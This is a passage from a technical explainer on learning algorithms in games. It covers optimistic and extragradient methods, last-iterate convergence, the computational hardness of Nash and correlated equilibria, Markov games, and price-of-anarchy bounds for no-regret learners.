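$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

With steps of size 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 each time. After 1,000 steps, the players are about 145 times as far away as when they started. Each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the players' position, so it takes them slightly farther out, and they spiral away from the equilibrium. Smaller steps only slow this down. If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium stays bounded, but they still don't converge.

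Probabilities can't grow without bound, but they can cycle too. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, in an idealized version where players adjust continuously instead of in rounds. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof uses a measure of distance from equilibrium that stays constant throughout play. Average regret still falls in proportion to $1/t$, so a learner's regret doesn't indicate whether its strategy is converging.

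Moving in rounds makes matters worse, for the same reason as in the $xy$ example. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the players can spiral out towards the edge of the set of strategies, where some action has almost no probability. The paper's results imply that, with a constant learning rate, the players move away at a geometric rate from an equilibrium that uses every action, at least until they near the edge. A rock-paper-scissors player who almost never plays one of the three moves has an exploitability of at least about 1/3.

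The guarantee applies to the average strategy over training, but people usually deploy the last agent trained. Averaging is easy when a strategy is a table of probabilities. But Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it isn't clear how to average strategies represented by neural networks. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. Some deep learning methods for poker-like games instead train a second network to imitate the average. A developer could also store every version and draw one at random for each game, but this reproduces the average only as long as the opponent can't tell which version it is facing.

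### Looking ahead

One way to stop the circling is to look a step ahead. In the extragradient method, each player first works out where both would land after an ordinary step. It then goes back and takes its real step in the direction that would be best from there. In the $xy$ game, this gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(y_t + \eta x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - \eta y_t)$$

and the squared distance from equilibrium changes by a factor of $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. With steps of size 0.1, this is about 0.990. After 1,000 steps, the players are about 145 times closer to equilibrium than when they started.

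The extragradient method evaluates the game twice per step. Optimistic methods avoid this by assuming that the next round will resemble the last one. Each player counts its latest payoffs twice, then removes the extra copy a round later. In the $xy$ game with steps of size 0.1, this also multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 0.990 per step in the long run. Optimistic multiplicative weights likewise bases its weights on all past payoffs, counting the most recent ones twice.

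When both players use this algorithm, their total regret stays below a constant however long they play. Tsuchiya's analysis shows why. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, the first player's regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$2\ln m + \frac{P}{2} - \frac{S}{2}$$

where $m$ is its number of actions. $P$ measures how much the player's prospects changed from round to round. To calculate it, take the largest change in what any of the player's actions would have earned, square it, and add up the squares over all rounds, starting from payoffs of zero. $S$ measures how much the player's own strategy changed, and adds up the squares of the total change in its probabilities. But the first player's prospects change only if the second player's strategy does, and by no more than it does. So when we add the two players' bounds, the last term of each cancels the middle term of the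 other, except in the first round. What remains is

$$2(\ln m + \ln n) + 1$$

where $n$ is the second player's number of actions. With three actions each, this is 5.4 points in total, whether they play 10,000 rounds or 10 million. After 10,000 rounds, the exploitabilities of the average strategies add up to at most 0.00054, compared with 0.084 for ordinary multiplicative weights. Tsuchiya also proves a matching lower bound, so a better analysis of this algorithm could hardly improve the figure.

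The cancellation works only if the opponent uses the same algorithm. Against an opponent who keeps switching, the middle term can grow every round, and the bound is no longer useful. An algorithm can have constant regret in self-play and still offer no protection against an adversary. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) studies an optimistic version of the rule that always plays the action with the best record. It proves that two such learners have constant total regret in two-action games with a single equilibrium that uses both actions. Yet the rule is deterministic if it breaks ties in a fixed way, so an adversary who knows the rule can predict every move.

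### How the optimistic method gets stuck

Optimistic multiplicative weights does eventually converge in the strategies actually being played if the game has a unique equilibrium. But Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved that this can take arbitrarily long, even with two actions each. They used a family of games with a parameter $\delta$. Here is the game for $\delta = 0.01$, with the amounts that Row pays Column:

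| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Row plays second action | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays its first action 99% of the time and Column plays its first action 49.5% of the time. Suppose both start at 50%. Column averages 0.75 from its second action and only 0.255 from its first, so it moves towards its second, and Row responds by moving towards its first. Once Row almost always plays its first action, Column's first action is better by only 0.01 a round, so Column takes hundreds of rounds to drift back.

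All this time, Row's first action gives it a smaller loss than its second would, and the algorithm adds up the difference. Once Column plays its first action more than 50% of the time, Row's second action becomes the better one, but the accumulated difference takes hundreds more rounds to cancel. Column keeps shifting towards its first action during those rounds, and by the end of them Row could reduce its loss by several tenths of a point per round by switching. A smaller $\delta$ makes everything slower, so for any number of rounds, there is a game in which the players are still far from equilibrium at the end.

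*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing a round at random is hardly better than choosing the last one. In the same family of games, the bad stretch starts within about $(1/\delta)\ln(1/\delta)$ rounds and lasts about $1/\delta$ rounds, a substantial part of the run. The expected exploitability of a randomly chosen round, summed over both players, can therefore be as large as a constant divided by $\ln T$. Halving an error of that size requires squaring the number of rounds. A developer who stores every version and deploys one at random gets little protection in such a game if the opponent can identify the version, even though the average of the versions is excellent.

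The best version in the run is much better. Cai and colleagues proved that its exploitability falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$ in two-action games whose equilibrium uses both actions, and Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) improved the rate to about $T^{-1/2}$ in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* But using the best version requires finding it, which means computing the exploitability of many versions.

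Lazarsfeld and colleagues also explain the slowness more generally, for games with a unique equilibrium that uses every action. They define an energy that is lowest at the equilibrium. Ordinary multiplicative weights tends to increase this energy, and the optimistic version decreases it. The size of the decrease depends on how strongly the players' probabilities respond to payoffs. When an action's probability is close to zero, it barely responds, so the energy hardly falls and the players keep circling. If the equilibrium rarely uses some action, the players spend a lot of time near such low probabilities.

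The resulting rate depends on the smallest probability in the equilibrium, $p$. Ignoring constants, the number of rounds needed to reduce the distance from equilibrium by a fixed factor grows like $e^{1/p}$, which is about 22,000 when $p$ is 10% and about 485 million when $p$ is 5%. A matching lower bound shows that this slowness comes from the algorithm rather than from a loose proof. It is a serious weakness because good strategies in poker and many other games use some actions rarely.

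### Algorithms that forget

Row gets stuck because its weights depend on everything that has happened since the first round. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent keeps no such record. It takes an optimistic step directly on the probabilities and, if the result isn't a valid set of probabilities, moves to the nearest valid set. Once the probability of Row's second action has reached zero, further evidence against that action has no effect, so the probability can rise again almost as soon as the evidence favours the action.

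The exploitability of this algorithm's current strategies falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, at a rate that does not depend on how rare the equilibrium's actions are. Memory seems to make the difference here. Cai and colleagues' 2025 work on random rounds also covers a close relative that uses the same geometry but keeps a running total of past payoffs. With that algorithm, play in even a randomly chosen round can stay a constant distance from equilibrium.

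Forgetting is a disadvantage in large games, because the bounds for gradient methods grow with a power of the number of actions, whereas those for multiplicative weights grow only with its logarithm. Other gradient methods improve the rate to $1/T$ by pulling each step back towards the starting point, with a force that weakens over time. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), researchers don't yet fully understand the best attainable rate, so it is unclear whether any algorithm can beat $1/T$ in matrix games.

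### Playing the average

In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) have the players use their average strategies, since those are the ones that converge. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background, which proposes a strategy $x_t$ every round, but plays the average of all proposals so far.

The difficulty is that the background algorithm needs to know how its proposals would have done against the opponent's proposals, and nobody played those. Linearity solves this. Let $\bar g_t$ be the list of what each action earns against the opponent's average in round $t$. The list for the opponent's latest proposal is then

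$$g_t = t\,\bar g_t - (t-1)\,\bar g_{t-1}$$

For example, if an action earned 0.50 against the opponent's average in round 9 and 0.53 in round 10, it would have earned 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80 against the tenth proposal. The background algorithms therefore behave exactly as if they were playing each other. With optimistic multiplicative weights in the background, the error of 0.00054 after 10,000 rounds now applies to the strategies the players use in round 10,000. The error shrinks like $1/T$ and grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

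The method has to compute the same average, so it doesn't help a developer who can't average neural networks. Developers who can do this could also train in the usual way and deploy the average at the end, so playing the average throughout training is useful mainly when an agent has to perform well while it is still learning.

It also assumes that the opponent is doing the same. If the opponent in the example did something else in round 10, the 0.80 would be meaningless, and multiplying by $t$ makes such errors larger as the game goes on. As a safeguard, Cai and colleagues suggest that the player track its own regret, which grows no faster than $\ln T$ if everybody follows the method. If regret exceeds this limit, the player switches to a standard algorithm whose total regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ against any opponent. An adversary can therefore prevent convergence, but the player's average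 regret per round still goes to zero.

### What the learners need to see

So far, each player has seen what every action would earn against the opponent's mixed strategy. But a learner often sees only the payoff of the action it took, which researchers call bandit feedback. The average strategies can still approach equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$, but Fiegel and colleagues proved that the strategies used in each round cannot approach it that fast if the players don't see each other's actions.

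The proof uses two slightly different versions of a game. At equilibrium, the first player needs a different strategy in each version, while the second player chooses by coin toss in both. But when the second player does this, both of the first player's actions earn the same on average in either version, so the first player can't tell which version it is in. It can learn this only while the second player strays from equilibrium, and it learns less from smaller deviations.

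Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, show that seeing the opponent's actions removes this obstacle. Their algorithm estimates the payoff table from the observed pairs of actions, solves a version of the estimated game that keeps every action in use, and plays the solution for twice as long as the previous one before updating again. Here are the best known rates, with the number of rounds needed for an error of 0.01 if we ignore constants and logarithms:

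| What converges | What each player sees | Rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strategies | Own payoff | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| Strategies in play, in expectation | Own payoff | $T^{-1/3}$ | 1 million |
| Strategies in play, with high probability | Own payoff | $T^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |
| Strategies in play, with high probability | Own payoff and opponent's action | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
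| Strategies in play | Payoff of every action against the opponent's mixed strategy | $T^{-1}$ | 100 |

Some of these methods also need the players to coordinate. In the bandit version of Cai and colleagues' method, which achieves $T^{-1/5}$, both players must hold their strategies fixed for the same long blocks of rounds while they estimate payoffs. In one of Fiegel and colleagues' two algorithms, the players share a random number at the start so that they explore in the same rounds. Neither requirement is a problem in self-play, where one developer controls both players and can let each see the other's actions. An agent that learns by playing against strangers can't count on them to coordinate in these ways, and they may have no interest in converging.

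## Can equilibria be found in every game?

The convergence results so far apply to two players with exactly opposed interests, but John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. His proof gives no efficient way to find one, and computer scientists have strong evidence that no efficient method exists, either for a programmer who knows all the payoffs or for agents that learn by playing. Correlated equilibria are much easier to find, but in games with many states they also become hard to find if the players must behave the same way every time they return to a state.

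### Why Nash equilibria are hard to compute

With two players, the hard part of finding an equilibrium is working out which actions each player uses. Once those are known, linear equations give the probabilities, because a player who mixes several actions must expect the same payoff from each. But with 50 actions each, there are about $10^{15}$ possible sets of actions per player and $10^{30}$ pairs of sets. Linear programming avoids this search in zero-sum games, but every known method for general-sum games takes exponentially long in some cases.

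The evidence that no method can do much better comes from a class of problems called PPAD. Its model problem is set in a maze of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street in and one street out. Given a junction where a path begins, the task is to find another junction where a path begins or ends. One must exist, since the path can't go on forever or loop back on itself. But the maze may have $2^{100}$ junctions, described only by a short program that lists each junction's neighbours, and walking to the end could take far longer than the age of the universe. In 2006, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means a fast method for it would also solve every such maze quickly. Chen and Deng proved the same for games with only two players.

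For most purposes an approximate equilibrium would do. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the smallest error that anyone can guarantee in polynomial time (time that grows at most as a power of the size of the payoff table) is about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. As the number of players grows, this error approaches 1, which any strategies would satisfy.

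Smaller errors are possible with more time. If we draw a modest number of actions at random from an equilibrium strategy and play each of them equally often, the result is nearly as good as the equilibrium. An algorithm can therefore try every short list of actions, which takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps for a game with $n$ actions per player, or about $10^{21}$ steps for 1,000 actions if we ignore constants. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed error no algorithm can be much faster, provided that the maze problem takes exponential time. Deng and colleagues extended the result to every error below 1 in games with enough players, so even strategies from which nobody can gain more than 0.99 by switching would take this long to find.

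Assumptions about running time may be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude announced refutations of a similar hypothesis about 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The announced refutations rely on algorithms that run in slightly less than exponential time. Deng and colleagues point out that speedups this small would not contradict the assumption about PPAD.

### Why correlated equilibria are easier

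The conditions that make a distribution $\sigma$ a correlated equilibrium are linear. For every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i}) \left[ u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \right] \ge 0$$

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Linear programming solves such systems efficiently. For two players with 50 actions each, the program has 2,500 unknowns and 4,900 conditions of the kind shown, which is a small problem for a modern computer. Linear programming can also find the best correlated equilibrium by some linear measure, such as the players' total payoff.

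At the intersection described earlier, let $a$ be the probability that both drivers yield, $b$ that only the second goes, $c$ that only the first goes, and $d$ that both go. A driver told to yield must not gain by going, which requires $a \le 2b$ and $a \le 2c$. A driver told to go must not gain by yielding, which requires $b \ge 2d$ and $c \ge 2d$. The drivers' total payoff is $12a + 9(b + c)$, which is highest when $a = 1/2$, $b = c = 1/4$ and $d = 0$. These are the probabilities of the traffic light that gave each driver 5.25, so no light that both drivers would willingly obey gives them a higher total.

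In a Nash equilibrium, the drivers must also choose independently, which here means that $ad = bc$. A linear program can't include this condition because it multiplies unknowns. The condition also means that the average of two Nash equilibria may not be a Nash equilibrium, whereas the average of two correlated equilibria is always a correlated equilibrium. For example, tossing a coin to decide which driver goes averages two Nash equilibria, but then $b = c = 1/2$, so $ad$ is 0 while $bc$ is 1/4.

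Linear programming becomes impractical with many players because the table of joint actions is too large to write down, but players who each keep their swap regret low still approach a correlated equilibrium. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that finding a correlated equilibrium can also be PPAD-hard when players choose from a continuous range of strategies.

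An agent that only wants its security value avoids most of these difficulties. It can treat all the other players as a single opponent trying to minimize its payoff. This makes the game two-player and zero-sum, so linear programming can solve it if the payoff table is small enough to write down.

### Can players learn what they can't compute?

A common defence of Nash equilibrium is that players will get there eventually. If some learning rule with easy steps always got there quickly, a programmer could simulate the players and read off the equilibrium, so PPAD-hardness counts against fast learning. It does not exclude a rule that gets there slowly. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that in a certain strong sense no such rule exists, however much time and computing power the players have. They used this game, in which each cell gives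 Row's payoff, then Column's:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row plays C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA (Row's action first) are Nash equilibria. In this order, only one player's action changes at each step, including the step from CA back to AA. That player is indifferent between the two actions, and the other player cannot gain by switching at any mixture of them. So these mixtures are equilibria too, and together they form a ring.

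Each player can choose two probabilities freely, so the set of all strategy pairs is a solid four-dimensional block without holes. Suppose that a continuous rule drew the whole block into a thin tube around the ring, and that players who started near the ring stayed near it. The rule would then carry a sheet stretched across the ring into the tube without tearing it, while the sheet's edge still went once around. That is impossible because a sheet inside the tube cannot span the hole in the middle. Some starting points must therefore never lead to the ring.

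The argument depends on a strict definition of convergence. Consider a rule that moves the players in a straight line towards AA and slows to a stop at any equilibrium. It reaches a Nash equilibrium from every starting point, even in this game. However, tiny errors could push the players around the ring from AA to BB and then slightly off the ring. The rule would then take them back to AA through strategies that aren't equilibria, and the cycle could repeat forever. Milionis and colleagues count a rule as convergent only if arbitrarily small errors can never sustain a cycle through strategies that aren't equilibria.

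The game is also a special case, which game theorists call degenerate, because the ring depends on exact ties between payoffs. After almost any small change to the payoffs, the game has only a finite number of equilibria, and the straight-line rule satisfies even the demanding definition.

Milionis and colleagues proved a version for approximate equilibria that doesn't depend on exact ties. With payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, it holds for errors up to about 0.09 and covers a range of games around the one in the table. But under its definition, a learning rule succeeds only if the approximate equilibria are exactly the points where the players can end up or cycle under small errors. A rule that always settled at one good approximate equilibrium would fail, though most users would be happy with it.

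### Rules that converge but are hard to follow

The straight-line rule is useless in practice because the players must know where an equilibrium is to take even the first step. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) suggests that every rule that always converges has a similar problem. Its "impossibility conjecture" is that if some rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, and each step can be computed in polynomial time, then P = PPAD, which means that every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. The conjecture covers even rules that take exponentially many steps.

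It has been proved that an easy way to compute the straight-line rule's steps would give an easy way to find equilibria in two-player games. One step from any starting point gives a direction, and an equilibrium must lie somewhere on the line in that direction. A position on the line depends on a single number, so in a two-player game the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities in one unknown, which can be solved in polynomial time.

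Biggar and colleagues also studied a rule that divides the strategies into regions around the equilibria. Players head straight for the equilibrium if there is only one, but if there are several, the rule bends their paths so that it stays continuous between regions. Someone who could compute a step efficiently could pick a random starting point, check whether the line ahead contains an equilibrium, and learn with near certainty whether the game has exactly one. That question is NP-hard, so efficient randomized algorithms would then exist for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Few computer scientists believe such algorithms exist.

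A more general result covers any rule with a progress measure, a number that changes in the same direction at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If both the steps and the measure are easy to compute, finding a Nash equilibrium would be a kind of hill climbing. Every problem in PPAD would then belong to a smaller class called CLS, which experts think is unlikely.

This leaves rules without an easily computed progress measure. Biggar and colleagues explain why the usual kind of proof would fail for these rules. A prover would ask for the rule's next step at various points and try to use the answers to find an equilibrium. An adversary can answer every question with a tiny step of a well-known rule, which the prover could have computed anyway. The adversary can then choose the steps everywhere else so that the complete rule matches those answers and leads to an equilibrium from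 every starting point. Unless P = PPAD, there are games in which the prover learns nothing useful this way. A proof would probably have to examine how a rule's steps are computed. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture.

### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

The rules so far could use everybody's payoffs to decide how everybody moves, but learning agents usually know only their own rewards. Economists call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's next move doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that certain classes of uncoupled rules can't converge to Nash equilibrium in every game. Such results often use a fooling argument, in which a player can't distinguish two games that differ only in the others' payoffs and so must react identically in both, even if the equilibria require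 different reactions.

Milionis and colleagues describe a later result by Hart and Mas-Colell, in which a random uncoupled rule converges almost certainly to approximate equilibria. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers only rules without randomness or memory.

The two drivers at the intersection can reach an equilibrium by following a simple rule. Each repeats its last action if that was a best response to what the other driver did, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both go or both yield, neither played a best response, so both toss coins. Half the time, one then goes and the other yields. This is an equilibrium, so they stay there. Neither needs to know the other's goal. But this random search scales badly. Twenty players with two actions each have about a million joint actions, and only one of them may be an equilibrium.

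### What learners may do instead

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, studied replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Two players have the same payoff table $A$ and start with the same mixed strategy $x$, so a single list of probabilities describes both. The probability of action $i$ changes at the rate

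$$\dot x_i = x_i \left[ (Ax)_i - x^\top A x \right]$$

The bracket is the action's payoff minus the player's average payoff, so actions that do better than average become more common.

Andrade and colleagues proved that this simple rule can approximate essentially any smooth system of equations. For any desired accuracy and length of time, there is a payoff table that makes the players' strategies follow the system to that accuracy for that long. The proof approximates the system with polynomials, then rewrites them as equations for competing species, adding species until all competition is between pairs. Finally, it converts the population sizes into probabilities.

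For example, Andrade and colleagues built a game with 11 actions in which the players' strategies trace out the Lorenz attractor, a butterfly-shaped path known from chaos theory. Tiny differences in the starting strategies soon lead to completely different play, yet each player's average regret goes to zero.

### Games with many states

In a Markov game, the players also need to decide what their strategies may depend on. A stationary joint strategy assigns a fixed distribution over joint actions to each state, regardless of time or history. With discounted rewards, stationary equilibria always exist. But *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This holds even with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed allowed error.

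The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player acts at each state. A mediator therefore can't correlate the players' actions, and its recommendation is just a mixed strategy for the player whose turn it is. So every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is in effect a Nash equilibrium, and is just as hard to find.

That left open whether the problem might be easier when the equilibria don't collapse in this way. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) showed that it needn't be easier. In the games it studies, both players act at the same time and both affect the rewards, but only one of them, the controller, affects which state comes next. The players' actions can be correlated in these games, but finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still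 PPAD-hard.

The proof builds a logic circuit out of states. At each state, the controller and the other player each choose 0 or 1. The other player earns 1 for matching the controller, and the controller earns 1 whenever the other player chooses 1. A state represents the bit 0 if the other player chooses 1 at most a quarter of the time, which makes the state worth at most about 0.30 to the controller on a scale from 0 to 1. It represents the bit 1 if the other player chooses 1 at least three-quarters of the time, which makes it worth at least 0.70.

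A NOT gate makes the bit at state $v$ the opposite of the bit at state $u$. At $v$, the controller's action 0 leads to $u$, and its action 1 leads to a final state worth 0.5. If $u$ stands for 0, the final state is better, so the controller mostly chooses 1, the other player copies it, and $v$ stands for 1. If $u$ stands for 1, the controller mostly chooses 0, and $v$ stands for 0.

Other arrangements of states give other gates. The circuit may contain loops. For example, a gate may feed its own output back to its input, which works only if the state stands for neither 0 nor 1. Finding values that satisfy every gate in a large looped circuit is PPAD-hard, and any equilibrium of the game gives such values.

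Both papers proved this for equilibria in which no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. A weaker requirement is that no player can gain on average over a given distribution of starting states. To show that a fixed error is still hard to achieve under this requirement, their proofs assume a conjecture called PCP for PPAD. The conjecture is essentially that it is hard to satisfy even most of a circuit's gates. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since announced a proof of the conjecture.

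### Strategies that depend on time or history

The difficulty disappears if players' strategies can depend on the time step. In a stationary equilibrium, the best action at a state depends on what the players will do later, when they may return to the same state, so the actions at all states have to be worked out together. With time-dependent strategies, a programmer can work backwards instead. If the discount factor is 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the programmer can start at step 44. They solve a one-shot game for each state at that step, add the resulting values to the payoffs at step 43, solve those games, and continue back to the first step. Each one-shot game needs only a linear program.

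Agents who don't know the game can learn such an equilibrium. In Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm, they also work backwards, and at each state every agent runs a no-regret learning algorithm to choose its own actions. The agents keep a collection of joint strategies that reach different states, and they treat rarely visited states as if they paid the maximum reward, which encourages exploration. Unlike with earlier algorithms for learning equilibria of this kind, the amount of experience the agents need does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

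With 10 states, three actions per player, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.1, the bound is still about $3 \times 10^{16}$ plays of the game, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agents also need a shared source of random numbers. Other algorithms learn efficiently by letting strategies depend on the history of play.

In games with a single controller, players need very little memory to play an equilibrium. Farina and colleagues explain that no-regret learning is efficient in these games if each player learns over complete stationary strategies. To play what they have learned, the players draw one shared random number at the start, which selects a stationary strategy for each of them to keep for the whole game. The resulting play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If they must instead redraw their joint action each time they visit a state, an equilibrium is PPAD-hard to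 find.

### Easier games and typical games

Equilibria are much easier to find in some classes of games. Besides two-player zero-sum games, the best-known example is potential games. In these games, whenever one player alone switches actions, a single function shared by all players changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

Suppose that ten drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's delay equals the number of cars on the road. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ cars take the two roads, the potential is

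$$\frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2} + \frac{n_2(n_2+1)}{2}$$

With eight cars on one road and two on the other, the potential is 39. A driver who switches to the emptier road cuts their delay from 8 to 3, and the potential falls by the same 5, to 34. Every switch that shortens a driver's delay lowers the potential, so drivers who switch one at a time can't return to an earlier arrangement. They stop at five cars on each road, which is a Nash equilibrium. If all the drivers adjust at once, they can overshoot, and learning in such games can even become chaotic.

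Simple learning rules also converge in two-player games where one player has only two actions. In fictitious play, a classic learning rule, each player best-responds to the others' past behaviour. In two-player Markov games with a single controller, fictitious play converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium if the players' interests are identical or exactly opposed.

PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, so it shows that some games are hard but doesn't show that most are. For example, suppose a two-player game has $n$ actions per player and every payoff is drawn independently at random. A cell of the payoff table is a Nash equilibrium if Row's payoff is the highest in its column and Column's is the highest in its row, which happens with probability $1/n^2$. There are $n^2$ cells, so the game has one such equilibrium on average, and for large $n$ the chance of at least one is about 63%. If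 there is one, a computer can find it by scanning the table. Games that arise in practice aren't random, but they needn't resemble the circuits in the hardness proofs either.

Learning rules may fail to reach an equilibrium even when it is easy to compute. Andrade and colleagues cite 2018 experiments suggesting that chaos is typical when agents learn in general-sum games. Chaotic learning can occur even in games small enough to solve exactly, so PPAD-hardness doesn't explain it.

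## Does low regret mean that a group of learners behaves well?

Learners who never reach a Nash equilibrium can still have low regret, and in many games low regret limits how badly the group can do. For example, suppose each road's delay rises linearly with traffic and drivers choose routes with no-regret algorithms. Under one further assumption, their total delay will average at most 2.5 times the lowest total delay a central planner could arrange. But low regret also allows some clearly unreasonable behaviour, and learners who adapt too fast don't have low regret.

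### The price of anarchy

We count costs here instead of payoffs. Let $C_i(s)$ be player $i$'s cost when the players' joint action is $s$, and let $C(s)$ be the total over all players. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many known bounds on this ratio follow from a single condition. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if any pair of joint actions, $s$ and $s^*$, satisfies

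$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \mu\, C(s) + \lambda\, C(s^*)$$

The left side is the sum of each player's cost when that player alone switches from $s$ to its part of $s^*$. The condition limits how much the players can raise one another's costs.

Now let $s$ be a Nash equilibrium and $s^*$ the cheapest joint action. Nobody gains by switching alone, so $C(s)$ is at most the left side, and therefore at most $\lambda C(s^*) + \mu C(s)$. If $\mu$ is below 1, rearranging gives

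$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*)$$

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose that this cost is $ax + b$ for $x$ users, with $a$ and $b$ at least 0. If $z$ players use a resource in $s$ and $y$ use it in $s^*$, then $y$ players switch to it, and each finds at most $z + 1$ users there, including itself. The resource therefore adds at most $y(a(z+1) + b)$ to the left side. For all non-negative whole numbers,

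$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^2$$

Since $b$ isn't negative, the resource adds at most 5/3 times its total cost in $s^*$ plus 1/3 times its total cost in $s$. The game is therefore (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and its price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

A game constructed by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias reaches this bound. Three drivers, numbered 0 to 2, share six roads, $u_0, u_1, u_2, v_0, v_1$ and $v_2$, and the delay on each road equals the number of cars on it. Driver $i$ can take a short route, $u_i$ and $v_i$, or a long one, $u_{i+1}$, $v_{i+1}$ and $v_{i+2}$, where the numbering starts again at 0 after 2. If all take their short routes, each has a delay of 2. If all take their long routes, each has a delay of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A driver who switches alone to the short route shares the first road with one other car and the second with two, for a delay of 2 + 3 = 5, so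 switching does not help. The long routes therefore form a Nash equilibrium with a total delay of 15, compared with the lowest possible total of 6 when all take their short routes.

### Learners who never settle

The proof uses the equilibrium only to show that no player would gain by switching to its part of $s^*$. Low regret implies the same thing on average. If player $i$'s regret is $r_i$ per round, its average cost is at most $r_i$ more than it would have paid by playing $s_i^*$ every time. Adding this up over the players and applying smoothness to every round gives

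$$\text{average total cost} \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i r_i$$

The last term disappears as regret goes to zero, and the players' actions don't need to converge. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four drivers choose among six roads, and the delay on each road again equals the number of cars. In some rounds they use only the odd-numbered roads and in others only the even-numbered ones. Two drivers always share a road, and the other two each drive alone. They can cycle through all such arrangements forever. Each driver's delay averages 1.5, and it would average the same if that driver stayed on one road, so nobody has any regret. The total delay is 6 per round and the optimum is 4, which is well within the bound.

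Similar bounds hold for auctions. *Learning in Games* (2016) gives a price of anarchy of 1.58 for first-price auctions of single items, which means that low-regret bidders achieve at least about 63% of the best possible total value. Other games aren't smooth. If players build the links of a network, for instance, one player's change of strategy may disconnect the network and make everybody's cost infinite. The bound also requires every player to have low regret, so it doesn't cover a group that includes a saboteur.

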